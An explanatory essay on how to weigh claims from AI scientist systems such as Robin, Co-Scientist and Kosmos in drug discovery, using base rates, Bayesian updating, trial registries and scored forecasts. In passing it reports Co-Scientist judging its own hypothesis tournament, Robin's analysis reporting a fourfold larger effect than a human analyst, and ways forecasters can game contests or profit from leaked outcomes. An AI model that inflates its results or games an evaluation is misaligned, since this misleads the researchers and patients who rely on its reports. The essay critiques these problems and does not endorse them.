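An AI scientist is a system that proposes hypotheses, plans or analyzes experiments, and reports its conclusions with little human direction. Robin, Co-Scientist and Kosmos, three of the best known, have produced claims about how to treat a disease or what drives it. The strongest published support for these claims comes from human cells, miniature livers and genetic data. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, even though they have usually also passed animal tests, so for now it makes more sense to test these claims than to believe them.

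AI-discovered drugs have done best in Phase I, which mostly tests the molecule. That success doesn't apply to Robin and Co-Scientist, which have mainly proposed new uses for existing drugs. Many of those drugs passed Phase I years ago, but it is still unclear whether they work against the new disease. Earlier AI predictions of new uses were right about baricitinib for COVID-19 but wrong about REC-994.

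### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse, a San Francisco organization that aims to automate science, built Robin from large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Robin*. When a user enters the name of a disease, Robin searches the literature, lists ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and suggests a laboratory test for each. A language model ranks the suggestions by comparing them in pairs. Robin then proposes 30 drugs to try in the top-ranked test and ranks them the same way. People run the experiments, and Robin analyzes the data and suggests the next round.

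The ranking model's choices are close to those of human experts. On average, about seven of its top ten ideas were also in the experts' top ten. It was also more consistent. When given the same pair of ideas again, it chose the same one 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. But expert judgment produced the drug industry's usual failure rate, so a model that imitates that judgment well should do about as well as the experts.

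The team used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping a layer of support cells in the retina clear away debris. The researchers tested five of its top suggestions, and one, a compound called Y-27632, made the cells clear more debris. Y-27632 blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. They then tested ten more drugs. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

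Robin calculated that ripasudil increased clearing 7.5-fold, while a human analyst calculated a 1.75-fold increase from the same experiment. The human analyst removed background signal and Robin didn't, but there was very little of it, so this doesn't obviously explain the fourfold disagreement. The researchers also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, the other ROCK blocker, so the comparison between the two wasn't even. Ghareeb and colleagues say a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

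The experiment lasted about four hours and used a laboratory line of retinal cells, which swallowed fluorescent beads instead of the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin had suggested. *Nature* published the work in May 2026. That month, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) updated their post, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, to report that the published work includes validation in stem cells from the human retina, which makes the result less dependent on one cell line. Robin also proposed KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily clock and that nobody has yet given to people.

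None of this tests the target claim that clearing debris faster will slow vision loss. The molecule claim is only partly tested. Ripasudil's use in glaucoma suggests that the eye tolerates it, but glaucoma drops act near the front of the eye and the retina is at the back.

People have also argued about whether the idea was new. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that some critics called it obvious in retrospect, and that FutureHouse agreed it was not a bold leap. Robin had read a paper showing that Y-27632 helped some retinal cells from human donors clear debris. This affects how much credit Robin deserves, but it shouldn't make anyone trust the claim less, because an idea that follows closely from existing evidence is more likely to be true than one that goes far beyond it.

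### Co-Scientist, leukemia and liver scarring

Google's Co-Scientist also rates its hypotheses by running a tournament between them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, found that these ratings kept rising the longer the system ran. Because the system judges its own tournament, the ratings could rise without the hypotheses becoming any truer. In a small test, experts ranked its answers to 11 research problems against those of three other AI models. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and a random order would give 2.5.

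The laboratory results are more informative. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and asked which might treat various cancers. For acute myeloid leukemia, cancer specialists picked five drugs from its top 30 suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukemia cells. One, binimetinib, did so at a concentration of only 2 nanomolar in some cell lines.

Doctors had already tried binimetinib against this leukemia in a Phase II trial, where it had limited efficacy. Those patients had relapsed or resisted earlier treatment, and Co-Scientist suggested giving the drug to newly treated patients instead, which might work. Still, the drug was very potent in a dish but disappointing in patients, which is a good reason not to read too much into the other cell results.

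The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukemia. Experts chose three of the suggestions, and one, KIRA6, worked. It halved the survival of one leukemia cell line at 10 nanomolar and took 180 nanomolar to do the same to a noncancerous line. That is a wide safety margin, but two of the other three leukemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, doses well above those that harm the noncancerous cells. KIRA6 is therefore a lead for one subtype of the disease at most.

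*Quo Vadis?* (2026) notes that critics, including the chemist Derek Lowe, have found Co-Scientist's results not very novel, and suggests that its dependence on open-access papers may be partly why. Gottweis and colleagues accept that it can miss work behind paywalls and has little access to negative results. The lack of negative results seems worse for reliability, because a system that draws mostly on reports of successes will overrate ideas that other researchers tried and dropped without publishing the results.

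Researchers at Stanford and Google also used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver scarring (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*). They asked it for drug targets among the proteins that control which genes are active. It suggested three, and one researcher chose two others from the literature. The team tested drugs against all five in miniature livers grown from human stem cells. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring, but drugs against the researcher's two did not. One of the successful drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer medicine.

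This is weak evidence that the AI chose better than the researcher. If two of the five targets work, an AI picking three at random would include both 30% of the time. Guan and colleagues also added the drugs at the same time as the substance that causes scarring, so they tested prevention, whereas patients usually already have scars when they see a doctor. They point out that many drugs for liver scarring looked promising before trials and then failed in people. They blame poor laboratory models and built the miniature livers to do better, but nobody knows how well the miniature livers predict results in patients.

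In Co-Scientist's most impressive result, researchers asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished experiments. Its top hypothesis, produced in two days, matched their answer. This is a better test than most because the experiments already existed, but it concerned a bacterial mechanism that researchers can study directly in the laboratory, not a treatment.

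### Kosmos

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, a company with close ties to FutureHouse. The system starts with a research question and a dataset. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that a run lasts up to 12 hours, in which the system writes about 42,000 lines of code and reads about 1,500 papers. Every statement in its final reports cites either a paper or the code behind it.

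That makes the statements easy to check. The team took 102 of them from three reports and asked scientists to reproduce each one or look for support in the literature.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Number of statements that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Mitchener and colleagues give the percentages, and the counts in the last column are the whole numbers that reproduce them. The overall figure of 79.4% is a poor guide to a medical claim such as "This protein protects the heart". That is a synthesis statement, which interprets data in the light of other research, and Kosmos got only 58% of those right. With 19 synthesis statements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 80%. If errors were independent, a conclusion that needed one statement of each type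 to be right would be supported about 41% of the time. Statements counted as accurate if experts could support them from existing data, which is a much weaker test than a clinical trial.

One of Kosmos's biomedical claims is that a protein called SOD2 reduces scarring of the heart muscle. Kosmos used Mendelian randomization, which treats inherited gene variants as a natural experiment. If people whose variants raise the level of a protein have less scarring, the protein may protect against it. Human researchers analyzed the same data and also ranked SOD2 first, with a similar effect size. They and Kosmos agreed on 31 of 32 significant proteins.

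This close agreement is good evidence that Kosmos ran the analysis properly. It is weaker evidence about SOD2, because the researchers had given Kosmos both the data and the method, and a flaw in either would mislead Kosmos and the researchers equally. Scarring, for example, was measured by an MRI signal that also rises when tissue swells. Kosmos also suggested how one variant might affect SOD2, but its explanation relied on a binding site that current databases don't show at that position. Laboratory tests were under way when the paper came out in November 2025. Because it has genetic support, SOD2 probably has better prospects than most new targets.

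Newer systems include the research agent for Alzheimer's disease presented in *DeepQuest* (2026) and Medical AI Scientist, which the same paper describes as finding gaps in the literature, forming hypotheses and carrying out experiments. LifeSciVC reports that Anthropic launched Claude Science in 2026, intending AI to take an active part in research and do more than summarize papers. The treatments suggested by Robin and Co-Scientist still needed preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia's May press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

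### From a claim to a probability

A reader can use the clinical trial record of AI-discovered drugs to judge AI scientists' claims in five steps: state the claim exactly, find out how often similar claims have been true, assess how rigorous a test the claim has passed, revise the estimated chance that it is true, and ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

The first step prevents the most common mistake, which is taking evidence for one claim as evidence for another. For example, the laboratory results mainly support the claim that ripasudil helps retinal cells clear debris, which is different from the claim that it slows the loss of sight.

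The second step is to find a *base rate*, the share of similar claims that turn out to be true. About 8% of drugs entering Phase I eventually win approval. A hypothesis not yet tested in animals should usually get a lower starting estimate, perhaps 5%.

To rate a test, one needs to know how often true claims pass it and how often false ones do. If the base rate is $p$, and true and false claims pass with probabilities $a$ and $b$, then after a pass

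$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose an AI scientist claims that each of 1,000 treatments works, and 5% of them do. Then 50 of the claims are true and 950 are false. A cell assay passes 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, which leaves 40 true claims and 285 false ones. Passing the assay raises a claim's chance of being true from 5% to about 12%, so about seven in eight of the claims that pass are still false.

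Now suppose that all 325 go into Phase II trials with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. About 32 true claims and 14 false ones pass, so the probability that a passing claim is true rises to 69%. The trial raises the probability far more than the assay did because false claims seldom pass the trial. Only 14% of the treatments succeed in this example, about half the industry's usual Phase II rate, which makes sense because companies normally discard many candidates after animal and safety tests, before Phase II.

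These percentages are invented, apart from the usual standards for a trial. Different base rates give the following results:

| Base rate | After the cell assay | After Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 30% |
| 5% | 12% | 69% |
| 10% | 23% | 83% |
| 20% | 40% | 91% |

The trial's false-positive rate also matters a great deal. A company that measures ten outcomes and announces only the best one could have a false-positive rate of up to 40%. At that rate, 114 false claims in the main example would pass along with the 32 true ones, and a treatment that succeeded in its trial would have only a 22% chance of working.

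Nobody knows how often false claims pass most laboratory tests, but the overall pass rate sets a limit on what a pass can mean. Since no more than all of the true claims can pass,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass}) \le \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{pass})}$$

Four of the eight individual drugs that Gottweis and colleagues tested against leukemia cells were active. If half of such candidates pass, passing can at most double the probability that a drug will help patients, for example from 5% to 10%. Eight drugs give only a rough idea of the pass rate, and an unusually strong result deserves more weight than a pass alone. But a high laboratory success rate, which developers present as good news, also means the test was not very selective.

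### When a mistake costs more

The last step depends on what someone plans to do with the claim. If acting on a true claim brings a benefit $G$ and acting on a false one brings a loss $L$, it is worth acting when the probability of truth is above

$$\frac{L}{L + G}$$

If a further laboratory experiment costs a twentieth of what a true result would be worth, a claim needs only about a 5% chance of being true to justify the experiment, so one with a 12% chance is well worth testing. If a useless drug harms patients four times as much as a good one helps them, a drug needs an 80% chance of working to justify giving it to patients. The 69% chance after a successful Phase II trial would not be enough, which is roughly why regulators ask for Phase III.

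Niazi proposes a similar rule for AI models of molecules, with four tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: reproducible results, good performance on sound benchmarks, predictions that hold up in new experiments, and predictions that agree with clinical data. The lower tiers are enough for exploratory work, but decisions with serious consequences need the higher ones. By this standard, the cell experiments on ripasudil and KIRA6 are roughly third-tier evidence. Niazi offers the tiers as a conceptual guide, not a regulatory requirement.

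The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 proposes a seven-step framework for deciding whether an AI model is credible enough for a particular use. The company defines the question and the model's role in answering it, then rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Higher risk calls for more evidence that the model is credible. The framework covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not drug discovery. Niazi still described the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

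The framework leaves out discovery, which is reasonable because a drug has to pass the same trials however people found it. It therefore gives no assurance that a hypothesis from Robin or Co-Scientist is correct. The framework would matter if a company used similar software to analyze a trial for the FDA. A fourfold disagreement between the software and a human analyst would then be a serious problem.

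### More hypotheses and lower odds

AI scientists reduce the work needed to produce hypotheses. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one long run did about six months of their own research, though an estimate based on the number of papers and analyses involved was about four months. There is no comparable way to shorten the trials that would test the results.

If a system lists its best ideas first, a longer list will contain a smaller share of true ones. Suppose 5% of its first 100 hypotheses are true but only 1% of its first 10,000 are. Among the hypotheses that pass the same cell assay, 12% from the short list are true, compared with 3% from the long list. A sponsor that can afford 30 Phase II trials would test three or four treatments that work if it used the short list, but probably one or none if it picked at random from the long-list hypotheses that passed.

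In this way, an abundance of drug candidates could worsen the industry's productivity, as Bruce Booth expects. The chief executive of Nimbus likewise warns in a LifeSciVC post that speed without judgment can "generate more noise". Shaywitz reports Jack Scannell's harsher view that training AI on data from poor biological models produces more wrong answers per second.

The long list contains more treatments that work, 100 instead of 5, so a team with a better assay could do better with it. For the claims that pass to be as reliable as those from the short list, the assay would have to pass only about 6% of false claims instead of 30%. The share of good ideas may also fall more slowly than in this example. Mitchener and colleagues found that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the length of a Kosmos run, at least up to the 20 cycles they tried. But collaborators judged which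 findings were valuable, and their judgment doesn't show that the findings are true.

### Proofs and trials

A large part of AI's reliability in mathematics and programming comes from checking, so its success on hard problems there is not a strong reason to think these base rates are too pessimistic. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that AI's headline discoveries depend on careful problem formulation and on strong checks, such as automated verifiers or experiments, to separate real discoveries from artifacts.

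Suppose a system is right 1% of the time. If it writes 1,000 proofs and publishes only those that a proof checker accepts, it publishes the 10 correct ones and no false ones. If it also proposes 1,000 treatments and publishes those that pass the cell assay from the earlier example, it publishes 8 true claims and 297 false ones. Almost all of its published treatments are wrong, even though it is as good at proposing treatments as it is at writing proofs.

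Quick checks also help a system improve. Shaywitz, summarizing Koller, writes that AI advances rapidly when feedback is fast, accurate and cheap, as when a compiler reports an error in a program. A system can make thousands of attempts, and its developers can train it on the ones that worked. Clinical trials provide far fewer results to learn from.

Mathematical problems also usually come with all the information needed to solve them, whereas finding the cause of a disease may require measurements that nobody has made. In that case, reasoning about the existing papers will not reveal the cause.

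An AI system's success in mathematics is still some evidence that it will do well in medicine. A system that reasons well should make fewer mistakes when it reads papers, writes code or designs an experiment, so a larger share of its hypotheses should be true. But Kosmos's record suggests that these skills carry over only in part. It did better at data analysis, which scientists could rerun, than at interpreting the results.

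### Old methods and new models

The trial record may make current AI look worse than it is, because the drugs now in late trials came from tools that are several years old. The published work on AI scientists also relies on models that are old by the standards of late 2026. The version of Robin described in *Nature* in May 2026 used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and Co-Scientist used Gemini 2.0. Gottweis and colleagues say that newer models can replace Gemini 2.0 without a redesign, and they expect much better hypotheses as a result.

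This objection is correct about the dates, but waiting won't resolve it. By the time drugs proposed in 2026 finish their trials, people will be using newer systems. We can therefore learn from trials how far to trust the newest systems only by generalizing from older ones.

The usual reply is that better models haven't removed the obstacle that stops most drugs. Primack and Rychlewski report that AI-derived drugs still hit the same Phase II bottleneck as other drugs. Koller argues that we don't understand human biology well enough for a clever AI to find cures hidden in existing knowledge. Shaywitz reports that Koller's analysis found that even databases of hundreds of millions of single cells sample relatively few disturbances in relatively few kinds of cell. Robert Nelsen, an investor who expects AI to fundamentally disrupt the industry, also says it first needs more data on cells and populations.

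History also supports the reply. Shaywitz points out that drug companies adopted recombinant proteins, genomics and high-throughput technologies without an obvious improvement in overall productivity. This suggests that even important new technologies rarely transform the success of drug development.

The reply is convincing about missing data, because if no one has measured what drives a disease, a better model that reads the same papers will have the same gap. It is less convincing about mistakes in reasoning. Kosmos got some interpretations wrong by misreading existing evidence, such as the binding site in its SOD2 explanation, and newer models may well make fewer such errors. They might also choose more informative experiments, which would help fill in the missing data. And the Phase II bottleneck that Primack and Rychlewski describe is for drugs from older methods.

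A reasonable compromise is to assume a higher base rate of true hypotheses for newer systems but keep the same standards for the tests. Even if better models raised that rate from 5% to 20%, a claim that had passed only the cell assay would have a 40% chance of being true. That would justify running many more trials, but not treating patients without one. Scored forecasts of trial results could show much sooner than the drugs themselves whether the higher base rate is right for newer models.

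## How to run a comparison that could settle the question

Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, reviewed the field and found faster early discovery but no demonstrated gain in late-stage success. Reviewing the same trials again would probably lead to the same conclusion, because the existing data can't separate the effect of AI from luck, target choice and selective reporting. A better answer requires new data collected under rules set in advance. Following every new drug from before its first dose would give the most direct answer, but probably not before the 2030s. Asking AI systems to forecast trial results could give a partial answer within about two years.

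### A registered cohort

A cohort study picks a group and follows every member to the end. Here the members would be drug programs, both AI-discovered and ordinary, and each would enter the record before anyone could know how it would turn out. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs*, a review of cancer drug development, similarly recommends that developers specify their validation plans in advance. The study could run like this:

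1. Before the first person takes the drug, the company files a dated entry naming the target, the compound and the disease. It states whether software proposed any of these and attaches proof, such as the ranked list of targets that a model produced. A company that wants to keep its target secret can file a sealed entry for the registry to open later.
2. Two assessors independently decide what AI contributed, using a copy of the file without the names of the company and the drug. If they do this before the first dose, there is no outcome for them to know.
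3. The organizers publish their definition of success before any results come in. For Phase II, it could be that the drug beat its comparator on the trial's main measure of efficacy. They should also record whether the drug moved to Phase III, since most baselines count that.
4. The company reports every discontinuation within 90 days, with the reason and the data. A panel classes the reason as efficacy, safety, poor exposure or business, but the program stays in the count whatever the reason.

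The definition of success has to include efficacy. BEN-2293 and REC-994 both met the primary endpoints of their trials, but those endpoints measured safety. A definition based only on primary endpoints would therefore count two of the field's best-known disappointments as Phase II successes.

Some companies will stop answering the registry. Borfitz (2023), in *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem*, notes that companies often don't report trial results, or report them quietly in quarterly filings. The registry therefore needs staff to read those filings and a rule that counts a drug as a failure if its company reports nothing for a long time, whether the drug is AI-discovered or ordinary.

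The biggest danger is that companies register only their most promising drugs. To check for this, the organizers can count how many of each company's new drugs appear on ClinicalTrials.gov but not in the study's own registry, and see whether those drugs do worse. If many are missing, the study has failed, however carefully the assessors worked. Medical journals made trial registration normal by refusing to publish unregistered trials, and investors or public funders could put similar pressure on companies to register all their drugs.

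Wrong labels would also hide part of any true difference. If a fifth of the drugs labeled as AI-discovered were really ordinary, and a fifth of those labeled as ordinary were really AI-discovered, a true difference of 11 percentage points would look like less than 7. Frequent disagreement between the two assessors would be a warning sign of wrong labels. If the study also admits older drugs, the organizers should ask the assessors to guess each drug's outcome, because assessors who guess well have probably recognized the drugs.

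### Matching with ordinary drugs

The registry would still be comparing different kinds of companies and targets. *Matching* pairs each AI-discovered drug with ordinary ones that resembled it at the start. The organizers should match on at least these traits, all measured on the date of registration:

- the disease, and whether the trial selects patients by a marker
- the type of drug, such as a pill, an antibody or an old drug with a new use
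- the target's history in earlier trials
- genetic support for the target
- the size of the company, measured by how many drugs it has in trials

*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (Siu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple measure of target history that would work here: the number of diseases in the same area of medicine for which companies had already tested drugs against the target. The date of measurement matters most for genetic support, because researchers often find the supporting evidence after a program has begun, so a drug with genetic support in 2032 may have had none in 2027.

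With ten disease areas, three types of drug, three sizes of company, and a yes or no each for target history and genetic support, there are 360 possible combinations, so most AI-discovered drugs would have no exact match. The usual solution is a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a drug with given traits is AI-discovered. The organizers then compare drugs with similar scores.

Matching can also remove part of the effect the study is trying to measure. If an AI system is good at finding targets with genetic support, comparing its drugs only with others that have such support hides that benefit. Matching on the target therefore makes sense for testing claims about molecules, where the ideal control is another drug against the same protein in the same disease, as Sotyktu was for zasocitinib. For claims about targets, the organizers should match on the disease, the type of drug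 and the company, but not on the target's history or genetic support.

Researchers can't match the groups on factors that no one has measured, such as how good a company's managers are or how reluctant they are to drop a weak drug. If good management raised Phase II success by 15 percentage points and were 30 percentage points more common in the AI group, that alone would create a gap of 4.5 percentage points between the groups.

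Researchers can look for such a gap by comparing the two groups on something AI should not have affected. If AI helped find the drugs but not run the trials, both groups should recruit patients equally fast. If the AI group recruits much faster, its companies are probably better run or better funded, and might have done better in Phase II even without AI.

Matching also increases the number of AI-discovered drugs the study needs. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 29% baseline takes about 137 completed programs if the baseline is known exactly, but about 175 if it has to be estimated from four matched controls per drug. Suitable controls may also soon be scarce, because ordinary companies are adopting the same software. If the assessors find that most "ordinary" drugs also relied on AI, the study can only compare drugs that relied on it more with drugs that relied on it less.

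### Random allocation

Randomization deals with unmeasured differences as well as measured ones. A large company could list its new projects and assign each by lot to a team with AI tools or a team without them. On average, the two groups would then have equally good managers, targets and budgets.

This comparison would not work well for approvals. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the approval rate, from 7.9% to 15.8%, the company would need about 260 drugs entering Phase I in each group and would have to wait most of a decade for the results. No company starts that many projects, and the AI tools would be obsolete long before then.

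Early decisions are much easier to randomize because there are so many of them. Suppose 10% of the compounds chemists choose meet a project's standards for potency and selectivity, and AI raises this to 20%. About 200 compounds from each source would be enough to show the difference, if the results are independent. A few projects could make that many in months. The company can mix the two sets so the laboratory doesn't know which compounds came from the AI.

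Targets fall somewhere in between. A company could ask an AI system and a group of biologists for 50 targets each, pick some at random from both lists, and test them in the same cells. The liver-scarring experiment with Co-Scientist was a tiny version of this. A larger one would show whose targets do better in the laboratory, though not necessarily in patients.

Such an experiment is most likely to fail because people in the ordinary teams use AI anyway, which the company could detect from software logs. The company should still analyze each project in the group it was assigned to, because the teams that break the rules may differ from the rest. Managers may also give the AI teams more money, which the company could check in the project budgets.

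*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes first running a locked model silently, so that doctors never see its predictions, and later comparing AI-assisted prescribing with ordinary prescribing in a randomized trial. A drug company could follow the same order. The silent stage matters because a company that sees a pessimistic forecast may cancel the trial, and then nobody can find out whether the forecast was right.

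### Scoring forecasts of trial results

The quickest test is to ask an AI system, before each trial reports, for the probability that it will succeed. The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of such forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast probability for trial $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the trial succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) explains that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probability rather than exaggerating it.

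An AI system should at least beat someone who knows nothing about a trial except the industry's usual Phase II success rate, and so always says 29%. Here is how the two might compare on four invented trials:

| Trial | Result | AI forecast | Squared error of AI | Squared error of 29% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 70% | 0.090 | 0.504 |
| B | Failure | 20% | 0.040 | 0.084 |
| C | Failure | 10% | 0.010 | 0.084 |
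| D | Failure | 60% | 0.360 | 0.084 |
| Average | | | 0.125 | 0.189 |

The AI wins, mostly because of trial A. If it had given trial D a 95% chance, its score would have been 0.261 and it would have lost.

The Brier score differs from *calibration*, which measures whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If 29% of trials succeed, someone who predicts 29% for every trial is perfectly calibrated, but their predictions don't help anyone decide which trial to run.

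Four trials are far too few for a test. A modestly skilled AI might give half of all trials a 43% chance of success and the other half 15%, and be right about both groups. Its long-run score would be 0.186, compared with 0.206 for the constant forecast, and a comparison would need about 300 trials to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. For a much better AI, whose forecasts were 54% and 4%, about 70 trials would be enough. Even the modest skill would be worth having, because a company that ran only the half of its trials the AI rated higher would raise its Phase II success rate from 29% to 43%, though it would also lose the successes in the other half.

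Trials report results fast enough for this comparison. Lanier (2026) counted 262 trial readouts in May 2026, 81 of them in Phase II, in *Phase III wins in May span gene therapy, gout, and pancreatic cancer*. May was a busy month, and the January to May average suggests about 56 Phase II readouts a month, so 300 would take five or six months. But of May's 83 Phase III readouts, Lanier lists 17 as positive and one as a failure. If the others were updates with no clear verdict, and Phase II is similar, collecting 300 with clear verdicts would take about two years.

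This test is much faster than following a cohort of AI-discovered drugs because these forecasts can cover all drugs. But it measures how well an AI system judges existing drugs, and a system could be good at that and still be poor at inventing new ones.

### What existing forecasts show

Insilico Medicine, the company behind rentosertib, was early to publish forecasts before trials reported their results. Its inClinico system rated more than 40 Phase II trials run by small and mid-sized companies. By August 2023, 14 had reported, and Insilico counted 11 of its forecasts (79%) as correct. If 29% of such trials succeed, someone who predicted failure every time would have about a 39% chance of getting at least 11 of 14 right. Insilico also judged the results by stock price and included only companies whose shares had traded options. In a separate test on past trials, Borfitz reports, inClinico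 ranked a random success above a random failure up to 88% of the time, but for drugs with a new mechanism, which are harder to predict, it did so only about 72% of the time.

The best recent evidence comes from *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI models on 240 trials with no public results before the end of August 2025. The models predicted whether each drug would do significantly better than its comparator on particular measures. The best models got about 74% right, with yes and no answers weighted equally so that guessing would get 50%. A simple neural network trained on features such as a trial's phase and size got 68%. The same network also got 68% when predicting whether trials would meet their endpoints, while the best language model got 63%.

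So these models could predict something about trials, but they weren't clearly better than much older methods. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also old by now, and newer ones may do considerably better. Models have improved quickly at general forecasting before. *Foresight Arena* (2026) notes that in 2023 GPT-4 failed to significantly beat a constant forecast of 50%, and that a year later a group of twelve models roughly matched a crowd of 925 people.

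More companies should do what the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT did in July 2026, when it gave the news agency Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials. *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026) reports that by October it had been right about five of six. It correctly expected the muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran to fail, while Novartis's chief executive was predicting peak sales of $5 billion a year. Its one error was expecting the heart drug pelacarsen to succeed. Someone guessing by coin flip would get at least five of six right 11% of the time, and if ten start-ups guessed at random, there would be a 69% chance that at least one did this well.

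BioinvestGPT also predicts that zasocitinib will fail in Phase II trials for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, with results expected by the end of 2026. Takeda's research chief told Reuters that he had "immense confidence" in the drug's mechanism. A Biogen executive, whose lupus drug BioinvestGPT also predicts will fail, objected that algorithms trained on historical data may be biased towards predicting failure in a disease where little has worked. That worry is reasonable, and comparing each forecast with the success rate for that disease as well as with 29% would address it.

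Some published scores are hard to interpret because they lack such a comparison. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.238 for Phase II trials in neuroscience. The researchers scored their model against estimated probabilities of success instead of yes-or-no results, so 0.238 can't be compared with the better score of 0.206 that always predicting 29% would get if 29% of the trials had succeeded.

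### Leaked results and selected questions

A model tested on old trials may already have been trained on their results. *DeepImagine* (2026) warns that earlier test sets include many trials whose outcomes probably appear in standard training data.

Siu and colleagues showed how large the effect of a leak can be. They asked six language models which targets would enter their first trial for a given disease in the following year. Without extra evidence, the models ranked a target that did so above one that didn't 72% to 77% of the time. Simply counting each target's earlier trials did about as well, at 75%. Evidence dated before the decision helped little. When the researchers instead supplied an up-to-date database, one model rose to 94%, because the database usually contained a record of the very trial it was supposed to predict. (Entering a trial is also not the same as succeeding in it,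 so even an honest 94% would show only that the model could predict what companies do.)

Keeping results out is hard because official registries can lag years behind the first public mention of a result. When Wang and colleagues checked 50 of their trials by hand, they found one doubtful case, in which the lead investigator had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

Wang and colleagues also suspected that some of the test answers were in Claude Opus 4.5's training data. It got 80% of the endpoint questions right for an earlier set of trials, some of whose results could have been in that data, but only 58% for the later set. However, GPT-5, which they did not flag as contaminated, fell from 78% to 58% on the same questions, so the later questions were probably just harder.

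A more reliable check is to plant a leak. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes two copies of a model trained on the same documents, except that one was also trained on the outcomes of the questions. That copy scored better as the researchers added more outcomes, and most of the gain was on the hard questions. An unexpectedly good record on hard questions is therefore a reason to look for a leak. The surest way to prevent leaks is to lock every forecast before the result exists.

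A company that locks its forecasts can still choose which ones to talk about. In August 2026, researchers reported that their locked model had predicted a 22% reduction in major heart problems in a trial of evolocumab, a cholesterol drug, and that the actual reduction was 25% (Yesil Science, *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial*, 2026). The forecast was impressively close, but doctors were already prescribing evolocumab, so the trial was fairly likely to succeed. The team also tested the model on 22 past trials, which is better evidence of its general reliability, though weaker than 22 forecasts made in advance would be.

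The organizers of a forecasting test should choose trials by a rule, such as including every Phase II trial due to finish in the next three months. They should publish all forecasts together and keep a list of trials that never report. If the AI scores well only when those trials are left out, its score can't be trusted.

Forecasters can also game a contest by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster who bets everything on one uncertain event, and makes all related forecasts fit that bet, has a better chance of coming first than a well-calibrated one. A forecaster could make such a bet on ten trials of drugs against the same protein. Someone who did this would do very well in one round and badly in another, so organizers should run several rounds and also report scores by target.

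### When there could be enough Phase II results

Suppose the registry opens at the start of 2027. If $L$ is the number of years from registration to a typical Phase II result, $r$ the number of results per year after that, and $n$ the number needed, the study will be complete in about

$$2027 + L + \frac{n}{r}$$

The main unknown is how many AI-discovered drugs enter trials each year, because published lists disagree so much. The table assumes that Phase I and the wait after it take a year and a half, that 70% of these drugs go on to Phase II, and that a Phase II result takes another two and a half years. It uses the 137 results needed to tell 40% from 29%.

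| New AI-discovered drugs per year | Registered before Phase I | Registered before Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2040 | 2039 |
| 40 | 2035 | 2034 |
| 80 | 2033 | 2031 |

Matched controls would add about eight months to almost three years, because they raise the number of AI-discovered drugs needed to 175. Registering drugs only before Phase II would save a year and a half but provide no new evidence about Phase I.

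A doubling of the Phase II success rate would show up sooner, since detecting it takes only about 20 results. At the end of 2025, Haque and colleagues' list had 52 drugs that had finished Phase I but not Phase II. The registry could admit those whose Phase II results are still unknown, if documents from before the trial show what AI contributed. If half of the 52 have Phase II results by the end of 2028, that will be enough to tell whether a doubling is likely, but not whether AI has made a smaller difference.
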